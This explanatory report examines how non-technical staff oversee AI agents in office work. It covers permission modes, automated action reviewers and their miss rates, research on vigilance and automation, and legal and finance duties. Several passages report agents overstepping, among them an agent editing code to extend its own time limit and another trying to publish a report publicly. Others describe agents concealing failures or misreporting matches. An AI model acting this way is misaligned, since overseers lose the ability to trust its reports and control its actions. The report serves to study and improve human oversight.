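# How Non-Technical Staff Supervise AI Agents: Interfaces for Delegated Work and the Quality of Oversight

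## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, a file store or accounting software. Given a goal, it plans and carries out a task of several steps. The user assigns the task, follows the work as closely as time and the software allow, and judges the result. Programmers were the first to work this way in large numbers. Lawyers, accountants, analysts and operations staff now do too, and much of the software they use grew out of tools for writing code.

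The word "agent" has no agreed definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and compare two current company definitions. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", concerns who does the work. Anthropic describes a model that directs its own process and use of tools, so its definition concerns who decides how the work is done. The second definition matters more for supervision, because a person who no longer chooses the steps has to find out what they were.

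Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from April 2026, describes a model working in a loop. The model plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until the task is finished or it needs something from the person. Each action is a tool call, a single step taken through software, such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only writes a structured request with the tool's name and the necessary details. Other software carries out the operation and returns the result. Before carrying it out, that software can pause and ask a person for permission.

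Inline assistants, which are older and less autonomous than agents, suggest the next piece of code or text while a person writes and change nothing until the person accepts. The person therefore sees each suggestion in the context of their own unfinished work. In a delegated task, the person gives the agent a goal, and the agent pursues it without direction at each step. The person may not see the work until it is done.

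Non-technical staff are people whose job is not software or data engineering, however expert they are in their own field. An accountant with twenty years' experience may be unable to read the script an agent wrote to compare two spreadsheets, but may know that a certain supplier never bills in round thousands. A programmer could read the script but might not know that about the supplier. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) treat solid knowledge of the subject as a precondition for stepping in when automation fails, and warn that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire that knowledge. If they are right, a junior accounts clerk is worse placed than the veteran, though neither can code. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced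 developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language. An accountant whose agent works by writing scripts is always in a similar position.

### Where a person can step in

Suppose a finance employee has 400 supplier invoices to process at the end of the month. Each should match a purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy and at what price. The employee asks an agent to match the invoices to the orders and prepare a payment file for the company to send to its bank, listing each payee, account number and amount. The agent can open the invoice folder, query the purchasing system and write files.

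The employee has the most influence before the agent starts work, when setting the task and its limits. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, calls this steering and divides it into configuration and guidance. Configuration sets what the agent can access and which actions need approval. Guidance covers the substance of the task, such as what counts as a match, how to treat a partial delivery, or how many cents of difference to accept. An employee who gives too little guidance leaves the agent to settle these points, while one who writes out the whole method saves very little work by delegating.

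Next, if the software offers plan approval, the agent lists its proposed steps and the employee accepts or changes them before work starts. The employee might notice, for example, that matching on supplier name and total amount won't distinguish between the monthly bills of a cleaning firm that always charges the same sum. Reading a plan once can replace dozens of interruptions, and Anthropic reports that its users most want to exercise judgement over overall strategy. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would then do, but nothing guarantees that an agent will follow its plan.

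The employee can watch the agent while it works. Most products display a button to stop the agent and a trace, which is a record of its steps, reasons, sources and screenshots. Watching closely uses up the time that delegation was meant to save.

The software can also show the employee a permission prompt, which asks them to allow or deny a single action. If each invoice takes three tool calls (open it, look up the order, record the outcome), the job comes to 1,200 calls, and answering a prompt for each would take three hours and twenty minutes at ten seconds a prompt. So products let people set standing rules that allow a whole class of actions in advance, require a prompt for each one, or forbid them. The employee might let the agent read anything and require a prompt only before it writes the payment file. Whoever sets those rules, often an administrator or the vendor through its defaults,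 determines which actions the employee will see.

Finally, the employee has to check the result. Suppose eight of the 400 matches are wrong. If the employee checks 40 invoices at random and makes no mistakes, the chance of missing all eight errors is still about 43 percent. Checking the totals would not help either if the right amounts went to the wrong accounts.

The design determines how many of these openings a person gets. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. At the second level, the user is a collaborator who can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. At the fourth, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent. The framework lists "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems at this level. At the fifth, the user is an observer with activity logs and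 an emergency off switch. The invoice job could run at any of these three levels.

### The gap between goal, plan and execution

Older office automation, such as accounting software, also did work that nobody watched, but it applied rules that someone had written beforehand. Passi and Singh write that the user of an agent delegates discretion as well as action, so the agent also judges which procedure to follow. The agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and the work can drift from the request at either step. They call the resulting difference between what the user requested and what the agent did the goal-plan-execution gap.

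In the invoice job, the drift might begin with the word "match". To the employee, it means that supplier, goods, quantity and price all agree, but the agent's plan checks only supplier and amount. During execution, the agent finds thirty invoices with no order number and pairs each with the open order closest in value. It then delivers a file with all 400 lines filled in. The employee would have been better off if the agent had crashed at those thirty invoices, because the crash would have revealed the problem.

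A similar failure occurred in a real system, which Sakana AI built in 2024 to run scientific experiments with a time limit on each. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often, but they also think the remaining failures will be harder to spot, because people stop checking after a long run of good work.

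A manager who hands the invoices to a new clerk also faces a gap, but can ask how the clerk handled the odd ones and usually get a usable answer. Asking an agent works less well. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions and their reports concealed failures.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

Passi and Singh name four things a person needs to supervise an agent: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of what it is doing, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Timely intervention depends on the other three, because a person needs a control such as a pause button and must understand the system and its current activity well enough to tell when to use it.

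In the invoice job, the employee may not know enough about how the agent works to supervise it. For example, their old accounting package may always have taken bank details from the company's own supplier records, while the agent copies the account number printed on the invoice. The employee has no reason to suspect this and doesn't check, so a forged invoice puts a fraudster's account into the file. Real users also misunderstand how agents work. In a study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent review, participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was, and some misjudged when they needed to take over.

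Observation fails if the progress panel shows "312 of 400 matched" but leaves out the invoices that the agent paired by value alone. The trace lists them, but several hundred lines down. Traces get long quickly. Passi and Singh cite a test in which researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words.

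Suppose the employee finds those pairings and types an instruction to set aside any invoice without an order number. The agent complies for the next fifty invoices, then loses the instruction among everything else it is processing and goes back to pairing by value. This is a failure of control, because the employee cannot enforce the instruction through settings that only allow or block the purchasing system as a whole.

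Intervention can come too late even when an employee understands the error and has the authority to stop the agent. For example, a supplier's statement might reveal on Thursday that the company has paid one invoice twice. The employee can find both entries in the trace, but the bank processed the payment file on Wednesday, so stopping the agent won't prevent the second payment.

In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders put the most effort into intervention, some into control, and the least into knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh suggest this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. They did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, so the four conditions are well argued but still need testing in offices.

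Other researchers list different elements. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. They say effective oversight depends on epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access roughly covers knowledge and observation, and causal power covers control and the ability to intervene. The other two concern the state of the supervisor. An employee who wants to send a file before a six o'clock deadline could have perfect information and every control, and still approve it without proper scrutiny. Passi and Singh address that pressure elsewhere, advising organisations to give supervisors time, training and authority along with the responsibility.

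### Older research on people who watch machines

Many concerns about supervising AI agents are decades older than the agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators in process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that taking over demands more skill than ordinary running because something unusual is happening, yet the operator's skill has faded from lack of practice. Knowledge of the process, which develops only through use and feedback, fades too. Bainbridge also noted the concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations could not replace. The same concern applies when a finance employee who matched invoices by hand for years is succeeded by someone who has only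 ever supervised the agent.

Operators also need a feel for the current state of the process. Those who ran a plant manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. Someone who first opens the invoice job at invoice 312 doesn't have that feel for how the job is going.

Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure that it does. If the computer applies its rules faster and to more factors than a person can, nobody can check each step in real time. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and has no clear standard for that if human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

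The invoice case is milder in some respects. The employee can judge any single match well, perhaps in a minute, but checking all 400 would take a day. Stopping is also easy. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever that is simple and inexpensive, and an invoice run, unlike an aircraft, can wait until morning, as long as the file has not reached the bank. Office work therefore seldom requires the emergency takeover within seconds that plant designers feared, but the problems of fading skill and wandering attention apply almost unchanged.

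The research on attention began in the Second World War, when radar observers searching for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to the National Academies Press volume *Workload Transition*. He reproduced the effect in the laboratory with a task called the Clock Test. Detection declined after about the first half hour, a pattern now called the vigilance decrement. The review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reports that a telephone call, a rest or feedback on performance could restore detection. Urging people to pay special attention did nothing, which is relevant to every product that tells its users to check the output carefully.

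Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In a 1969 experiment that the review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six disks and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. They varied the share of displays with a larger disk from 2 to 36 percent, and people caught a greater proportion when such displays were common. Eight bad matches in 400 invoices is 2 percent, the lowest rate tested. Psychologists still dispute whether tired observers see less well, become more reluctant to report what they see, or have stretches when they stop looking. The parallel with file review is inexact because these subjects saw a new display every two seconds, whereas an employee reviewing a file can set the pace.

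Overreliance, a separate weakness, means accepting an agent's wrong output or action because the agent seems trustworthy. It can happen in the first minute. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used the word for what they called the misuse of automation, and linked it to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. They also described the opposite fault, disuse, in which people ignore or switch off a system, commonly after too many false alarms. An experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), illustrates overreliance. In it, 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid, and those who had only their instruments responded far more reliably. People with such an aid may miss what it fails to flag, or follow it when it is wrong. In the invoice job, the employee might check only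 the dozen items the agent marked as doubtful, or approve a bad match because the agent marked it as certain. The students had no professional stake in the flight, and an accountant who must sign for the payments may well take more care.

Finally, habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt or review that has been repeated many times. The prompts arrive constantly and nearly always deserve the same answer, so choosing "allow" becomes a reflex. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". Bainbridge saw a similar problem in plants that made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

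Each kind of evidence on how well people supervise AI agents has gaps. Product documents show which controls exist, but not whether people use them well. Professional rules establish who is responsible for the work, but not whether that person can check it. Usage records show what large numbers of people did but seldom why, and many of those people are programmers. In experiments, researchers can plant an error and count who catches it, but the tasks are usually short, with little at stake. Interviews, fieldwork and surveys reveal reasons and workarounds, but they draw on small groups or people's own accounts of themselves. Incident reports and audits show what failures look like in real work, but incident reports alone can't provide a failure rate because people don't file them when the work goes well.

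## Product documents: from code suggestions to delegated office work

Anthropic and OpenAI publish launch posts, help pages and release notes for their agents. These documents show when each control was introduced and what the default settings are, but they describe how the agents are designed to be used, not how people use them. The companies also write them to sell their products, and most of the test results they cite come from programming.

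### How the interface changed

Programmers first used AI coding tools as inline assistants. GitHub's Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested a few lines of code ahead of the cursor, and the programmer pressed a key to accept them. Chat assistants, which became widely used with ChatGPT in late 2022, worked in a separate window. The user asked for a function or a paragraph, read the answer, and had to copy anything they wanted into their own files.

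Command-line agents made this copying unnecessary in 2025. Claude Code and Codex could run in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and could edit files and run programs themselves. OpenAI launched Codex in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2026). To keep programmers in charge, the makers of both tools had the agents request approval before acting. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which Claude Code reads freely but stops before most edits, commands and network connections. Codex had settings called "suggest", "auto-edit" and "full-auto", which programmers could switch between mid-session. Programmers were now approving commands, whose effects they had to predict, as well as text they could read.

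Anthropic writes in *Cowork* (2026) that it built Claude Cowork because developers had soon begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides coding. Cowork had the same foundations as Claude Code but ran in a desktop app, where the user chose a folder and described a task. Anthropic compared using it to "leaving messages for a coworker". It opened as a preview on 12 January 2026 for subscribers to the expensive Max plan, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, and became generally available on 9 April.

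OpenAI followed on 2 February with a desktop app for Codex. *OpenAI launches Codex app* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the app's more intuitive design could broaden Codex's appeal beyond software engineers. The app gives each agent its own thread and groups the threads by project, so one person can run several agents at once. OpenAI argued that the main difficulty had shifted from what agents can do to how people direct and supervise them at scale.

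Features for office staff soon followed. OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026), published on 2 June, introduced six plugins, each bundling apps, instructions and workflows for a particular kind of work, such as sales, data analysis or investment banking. It also extended annotations to documents, spreadsheets and slides, so users could mark part of a file and request a change, as developers already did with code. Ten days later Anthropic added a similar way of editing drafts. On 7 July it brought Cowork to the web and phones, and enabled its Microsoft 365 connector to send email and change calendars. Two days later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced ChatGPT Work, an office agent built on Codex technology. OpenAI also merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app.

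Until September, a Claude user had to choose between a conversation and a delegated task. Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* recommended Chat for a one-off question and Cowork for a clear deliverable that involved files or tools. Anthropic began merging the two on 16 September, according to *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026). The user now makes a request, and the model chooses whether to answer it or start a job that may run for an hour, a change noted in *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (Vonk, 2026). The old button incidentally helped with supervision, because pressing it reminded people that they were about to hand over work. ChatGPT still has a picker with Chat, Work and Codex as options.

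The merged version went first to the individual plans, Pro and Max. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan got it on 23 October. For smaller organisations on Team plans, Anthropic set it to turn on automatically on 1 December unless an owner objected, and it will retire the separate version on 1 February 2027.

### An invoice job in Claude

Suppose the finance employee with 400 supplier invoices opens the merged version of Claude on a desktop computer and types the request into the message box. When a task needs code or files, the chat continues on a virtual computer on Anthropic's servers. The user does not have to switch modes, according to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*.

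The employee first gives Claude access to the invoice folder through the desktop app and to the purchasing system through a connector, a link between Claude and an outside service. Claude can read and write local files only in connected folders. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends a dedicated working folder and backups, and advises against giving access to sensitive files "like financial documents". An employee who took that last piece of advice literally could not start the invoice job. The advice also fits poorly with Anthropic's own examples. *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* gives reconciling a quarter's spending as an everyday use of Cowork, and *Get started with Claude Cowork* suggests turning a folder of receipts into an expense report.

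The employee can also write instructions for the folder, such as a rule that an invoice without an order number never counts as a match. Claude can update these instructions on its own during a session, so the employee should reread them now and then.

Claude then makes a plan and may divide the work among several agents running in parallel. Anthropic tells users to review Claude's approach and then let it run. This is looser than Claude Code's plan mode, which normally blocks edits until the programmer accepts the plan. The programmer can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it before accepting it.

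The older side panel of Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act on web pages, offers something similar. Since November 2025, office workers have been able to approve a plan that lists the websites and the approach, and Claude must ask before departing from it. In the newer panel, which runs Cowork, Claude doesn't create a plan for approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. It may ask a question or two, and in manual mode it then requests permission for each action. An employee using the newer panel to collect invoices from supplier websites therefore doesn't get a plan, which would be the easiest place to notice that Claude intends to match on supplier and amount alone. They can ask for one in their first message, but they then rely on Claude to follow the instruction and wait for their answer.

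While the agent works, the screen shows its progress and reasoning, and the employee can interrupt with new directions. They can also follow the work from a phone, but the desktop app must stay open if the invoices are on their computer. In Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), a director at the car retailer Carvana describes notifications that arrive when Claude has results or needs input. An employee who relies on those notifications will not learn about the thirty invoices that the agent paired by value, because it has recorded them as matched.

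Anthropic says users shouldn't expect to validate every command. It suggests watching for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files that nobody mentioned or a task growing beyond the request. This is sensible advice for catching overreach, but the invoice agent can make all its mistakes while staying in the right folder and within its assigned task.

The payment file appears in the session, where the employee can preview and download it. *The Claude Cowork product guide* (Anthropic, 2026) says the work will include citations to the files and messages it is based on. If Claude has also drafted a covering memo, the employee can highlight a sentence in it, click "Edit with Claude" and type the change.

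Finally, the employee might schedule the job to run every month. Scheduled tasks run in the cloud, even when the employee's devices are off and nobody is watching. Anthropic recommends starting with low-risk work, checking the output after each run, and keeping sensitive files, purchases and outgoing messages out of scheduled tasks. By that standard, the employee should keep starting the invoice job manually.

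### A budget report in ChatGPT

OpenAI suggests learning ChatGPT Work on a task the user already knows well, such as analysing a month-end budget variance (the difference between planned and actual spending). This is good advice for supervision too, because an analyst who has written the report many times knows roughly what it should contain.

The analyst selects Work, which OpenAI's *Getting started* recommends for multi-step tasks that end in a result to review. They open Plugins in the sidebar and install the apps that hold the material, perhaps Gmail and Slack. Separate settings, explained in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, determine when ChatGPT may read from a connected account or act in it. These settings cannot override the employer's workspace policies.

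In its training material, OpenAI tells users to state the goal, trusted sources, constraints, output format and "review standard", without prescribing every step. For the budget report, the review standard might be that every variance above €10,000 needs a named cause and a ledger entry. If the analyst writes this down beforehand, they can check the finished report against it rather than judging only whether the report seems plausible.

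The analyst can follow progress, answer questions, change direction and approve important actions, or leave the job running and start another. When the report is ready, they can highlight a claim, such as one that a trade fair caused the marketing overspend, and ask where it came from. They can also mark a chart and ask for a clearer label. OpenAI says Codex changes only the marked part, so the analyst does not have to recheck a whole new draft. But the agent that made a claim is also the one explaining where it came from, so the analyst still has to open the source.

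A scheduled version could repeat the report each month. In the original Codex app, the results of scheduled work went to a review queue, and ChatGPT users can now review every run in the Scheduled tab. But OpenAI also promotes a scheduled task that updates documents from new Slack and Teams messages and shares important changes with the team. Colleagues could read such an update before the person responsible has seen it. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's guidance that operations teams should check the sources, assumptions, calculations and proposed actions before anyone acts on a result.

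### Permission modes and their defaults

Cowork has three permission modes. In Manual, formerly "Ask before acting", Claude pauses for approval and the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny". In Auto, a second model reviews most actions, and Claude keeps working unless that model flags a problem. In Skip, formerly "Act without asking", Claude works without approval pauses or automated review, apart from a few fixed exceptions. Anthropic intends Skip only for tasks in which the user completely trusts every file, app and action involved.

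These modes interact with standing rules that the user sets for each connector tool, such as the tool that sends email.

| Standing rule for the tool | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs with no automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the automated check flags the action | Runs |
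| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Denied | Denied | Denied |

The first row could surprise people, because an employee who chose "Always allow" for the email tool to stop the interruptions has also exempted that tool from the automated check. Claude Code is stricter, since its auto mode suspends any standing rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Organisations get some protection. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, members cannot use "Always allow" for tools that make changes unless an owner enables the option.

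Anthropic is gradually introducing an "Always ask" setting, which lets an employee insist on approving every email, even in Auto mode. The user's answer then replaces the automated check, so no second check would catch a careless approval. The rule covers only the chosen tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another. Codex has comparable rules that allow, prompt for or forbid commands according to their opening words. Those rules suit programmers, but an accountant would find a rule about sending email easier to understand.

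When Cowork launched, Anthropic warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to and advised users to give very clear guidance. Cowork now requires the user to select "Allow" before it permanently deletes any file, whatever the mode. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode, by contrast, lets the agent delete files in the working folder without asking. One likely reason is that programmers usually keep a version history from which they can restore a file. Cowork's protection is valuable but narrow, because it does not apply when an agent overwrites correct account numbers with wrong ones.

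The default matters a great deal because many people never change it. When Anthropic merged chat and Cowork in September, Manual was the default, as Vonk noted at the time. On 22 October, Anthropic updated *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to announce that most Claude apps would begin switching to auto mode by default the following week for Pro, Max and Team customers. In late November, Anthropic said the change was still rolling out and included Ultra, a plan for heavy users.

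| Product | Plan | Mode in which new tasks start |
|---|---|---|
| Merged Claude app | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team | Auto, as the rollout reaches each account |
| Merged Claude app | Enterprise | Manual |
| Cowork side panel in Chrome | All plans that have it | Auto |
| Claude Code in a terminal | Pro, Max, Team | Auto, since August 2026 |
| Claude Code in a terminal | Enterprise | Manual |
| ChatGPT desktop app | All plans | Asks before going beyond the workspace |

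People who already chose Manual in the Claude app keep it, and administrators can stop new tasks from starting in Auto or remove that mode. An Enterprise employee may still start in Manual in the main app and find Auto in the browser panel. In the ChatGPT desktop app, automated review and full access each appear in the menu only after users enable them in the settings, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page.

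### How automated action review decides

Anthropic's version applies standing rules first, then sends tool calls to a classifier, a model used only to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

In an example Anthropic gives from its own offices, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. In the browser, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the check compares an action with the original request before Claude submits a form, sends a message or downloads a file.

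Claude Code goes back to manual approval by the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's Cowork guide describes the same fallback without giving the number of blocks.

In OpenAI's Auto-review system, the agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run routine commands without review. To do anything beyond that, such as reach the internet or change a file elsewhere, it submits a request. A separate reviewer agent reads a condensed transcript and the exact action proposed, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning, and returns a decision with a rationale. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, after a denial the agent must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user, and may not use a workaround to get the same result. Three consecutive denials, or ten in the last fifty reviews, stop the current turn.

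*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which denies seven. The agent finds another way forward in four of those cases and stops to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have produced 720 interruptions. The paper argues that so many requests make people less safe, because some users turn off the limits, write overly permissive rules or approve commands they do not understand.

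The reviewer also makes mistakes. It caught 90.3 percent of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far by transferring data unintentionally, weakening security or doing something irreversible. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. Anthropic reports that its classifier missed 7 percent of deliberately hostile cases after improvements, and that it caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. All of Anthropic's figures come from Claude Code. The company says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but evidence about programmers' commands only indirectly supports changing the default for invoices and email.

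For office work, the more serious limitation is that automated action review checks whether an action is safe and authorised, so it can approve a wrong answer. If the agent mistakenly pairs thirty invoices by value and writes the payment file to the permitted folder, it hasn't destroyed or leaked anything, and it has stayed within its task. Automated review may also leave the employee with fewer chances to notice the mistake. In Claude Code, auto mode encourages the agent to continue without stopping to ask clarifying questions. If the invoice agent did the same, it might never ask the employee about the missing order numbers, a question that would have exposed the misunderstanding.

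Overruling the reviewer is also easier for a programmer. OpenAI describes a command in Codex's terminal interface that lists recent denials and lets the user approve a single retry of one denied action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again. An employee who doesn't use the terminal can restate the request, but the reviewer may not accept the clarification.

### Checking code and checking documents

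Programmers had habits and tools for reviewing one another's work long before they had agents. The most basic tool is the diff, which shows the lines a change removes and adds. In the Codex app, a programmer can read the diff beside the agent's messages, comment on a line, or open the file and correct it. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode depends on this kind of review, because the agent changes files without asking and the programmer inspects the diff afterwards.

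If a contract has an earlier version, a lawyer revising it can use a word processor's comparison function, which is close to a diff. It shows that "may" has become "shall", but it takes a lawyer to see that this change matters more than a rewritten page elsewhere. A first draft and the payment file have no earlier version to compare against. Spreadsheets are even harder to review because one altered formula can change hundreds of cells. In OpenAI's July announcement, diffs and the review of proposed code changes belong to Codex, the part of the app meant for technical users. Office users have annotations, which help them correct a fault once somebody has found it.

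Programmers also have the advantage of tests, which run the code and compare the result with the expected one. They can repeat thousands of tests after every change. Some office work allows a rough equivalent. The finance employee could require the payment file's total to equal the total of the matched invoices, and every account number to agree with the company's supplier records. OpenAI says its finance team uses ChatGPT Work to reconcile data and verify results. But someone still has to decide what the right result would be, and an agent that has misunderstood "match" can check all 400 lines using the same wrong definition. Contracts have no such test, so a badly drafted liability clause may look fine until the parties are in a dispute.

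Version history makes mistakes easier to undo. Programmers record each set of changes and can usually return to an earlier state. Many online document services also keep old versions, but a folder on a laptop may not, so Anthropic advises keeping backups.

In the Codex app, each agent can also work on an isolated copy of the code, so its changes do not affect the main version until someone accepts them. Similarly, an employee can preview a new document in a Cowork session before using it. But changes to a shared calendar or a live customer record take effect at once. Anthropic's cloud sessions provide a different kind of isolation, which keeps the agent's code away from the user's computer and network. Anthropic points out that this isolation does not limit what Claude can do through the access it already has.

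A sent email can't be undone the way a file can be restored to an earlier version, and a completed bank payment may be hard to recover. Programmers also face irreversible actions, such as changes to a live system, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes ones themselves. The nearest substitute for undoing an email is to have the agent write a draft and let a person send it. "Always ask" gives a weaker version of the same protection. Anthropic's documents conflict on purchases made in the browser, so an employee reading them could not tell whether Claude would refuse or ask first. The permissions guide lists purchases and financial transactions as prohibited, but according to the August announcement, Claude asks before making a purchase.

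Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* also describes logs that administrators gained with Cowork's general release in April. The logs record tool calls, files read or changed, and whether each action was approved by a person or automatically. They go to the organisation's security software, where a security team could use them to reconstruct how a wrong payment happened, but the employee deciding whether to release the file is unlikely to have them on screen.

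Source citations are the most promising substitute for code checks because they let people review work in terms they know. An accountant who cannot read the agent's script can open the invoice behind a figure and see whether the figure is right. However, citations let people check only one item at a time, and only items the agent included. If the agent skipped an invoice, there is no citation to open, so the accountant has to search the original folder for what is missing.

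## Tools and professional duties in legal, finance and operations work

Software for lawyers and accountants includes some of the checks that a general office agent leaves to its user. Both professions settled who reviews work, who signs it and what records they keep long before AI agents existed, and their professional bodies are now applying those arrangements to agents. Operations staff, such as those running a call centre or claims desk, seldom have such a body, so their supervision depends more on what their employer's dashboard displays.

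### Legal work: reviewing contracts

Suppose a company wants to buy a competitor, and its lawyers need to know which of the competitor's 300 contracts let the other party terminate if ownership changes. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms and corporate legal departments, does this in a review table. Each contract has a row, each question has a column, and the software fills in the cells. The lawyer sets the questions in advance and the software sends nothing to anyone, so the lawyer delegates less than in the invoice job. Even so, six questions would produce 1,800 answers to check.

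In *Review Cells Improvements*, Harvey announced features for March 2026 that show the model's reasoning, a citation for every sentence and a confidence level in each cell. Harvey says that clicking a citation highlights the passage behind it. If a cell reports that a supplier may terminate the contract when ownership changes, the lawyer can read the clause and check whether it gives that right or only requires notice.

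At a minute a cell, checking the whole table this way would take 30 hours, so firms divide the work. Harvey's *Assign, Flag, and Filter in Vault Review Tables* (2025) introduced tools for assigning rows to colleagues, red-flagging doubtful cells and filtering for what is still unverified. Reviewers can also correct a cell or comment on it, as Harvey's *How to Comment, Edit, Verify, and Track Activity in Review Table Cells* explains. When satisfied, they click "Verify". The cell's activity record shows who verified or edited it, according to Harvey's *How to Edit, Verify, and Track Changes in Vault Cells*.

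A reviewer can also select many rows and verify them all at once, according to Harvey's *Using Review Tables*. This saves clicks for an associate who has read the rows, but the verification mark looks the same if the associate hasn't read them, and colleagues may then rely on it. Harvey's *Ask Over Review Improvements* gives examples of questions a user can ask about the table, including how many change-of-control cells are verified and which verified agreements mention anti-corruption terms. A partner who asks the first question could get a reassuring answer even if an associate verified every row in bulk without reading them.

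A lawyer can catch a misread clause by following the citation, but citations don't help anyone find a clause or invoice that the software missed. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a committee of five US accounting, audit and finance associations, describes a purchasing team whose software extracted discount terms from supplier contracts. When one supplier's new template used unfamiliar phrasing, the software recorded "no discount".

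In another case in the guidance, a legal team used an AI tool to find clauses allowing termination without cause. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. The team began sorting documents by type and sending faxes with low confidence scores to a person. It also required reviewers to confirm the extracted clauses before anyone based a legal decision on them. A quarterly check later showed that a supplier's update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse, and the team reversed the update within 24 hours. COSO does not name the companies in its cases or give error rates, so the cases illustrate how such failures arise but not how often they occur.

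The lawyers reviewing the 300 contracts would benefit from reading some of those marked "no clause" in full, starting with the scans. Harvey also describes an option to add a column that compares each contract with a reference file, such as the company's standard terms, and lists the deviations. Unlike a diff, this comparison relies on a model to decide what counts as a deviation.

### What bar associations require

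In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, set the national baseline for applying lawyers' existing duties to generative AI, including competence, supervision, honesty towards the court and reasonable fees. The Alabama State Bar likewise holds that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for the work. The law firm Akerman notes that agents have become far more common since the ABA opinion.

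California has gone into more detail about agents. At the request of the state's Supreme Court, the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers systems that plan, choose tools and act without a person's immediate involvement. It divides competence into two duties. Before using a system, a lawyer must reasonably understand its capabilities, data sources, limits and risks. Afterwards, the lawyer must use independent judgement to review, verify and correct its output. More autonomous systems require more oversight, and model updates call for a fresh assessment.

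Some of California's limits are specific enough to build into an agent's settings. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and an agent may not file papers or communicate with the court by itself. A lawyer also may not let an agent send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review. A lawyer who gave an office agent standing permission to send email would remove that review.

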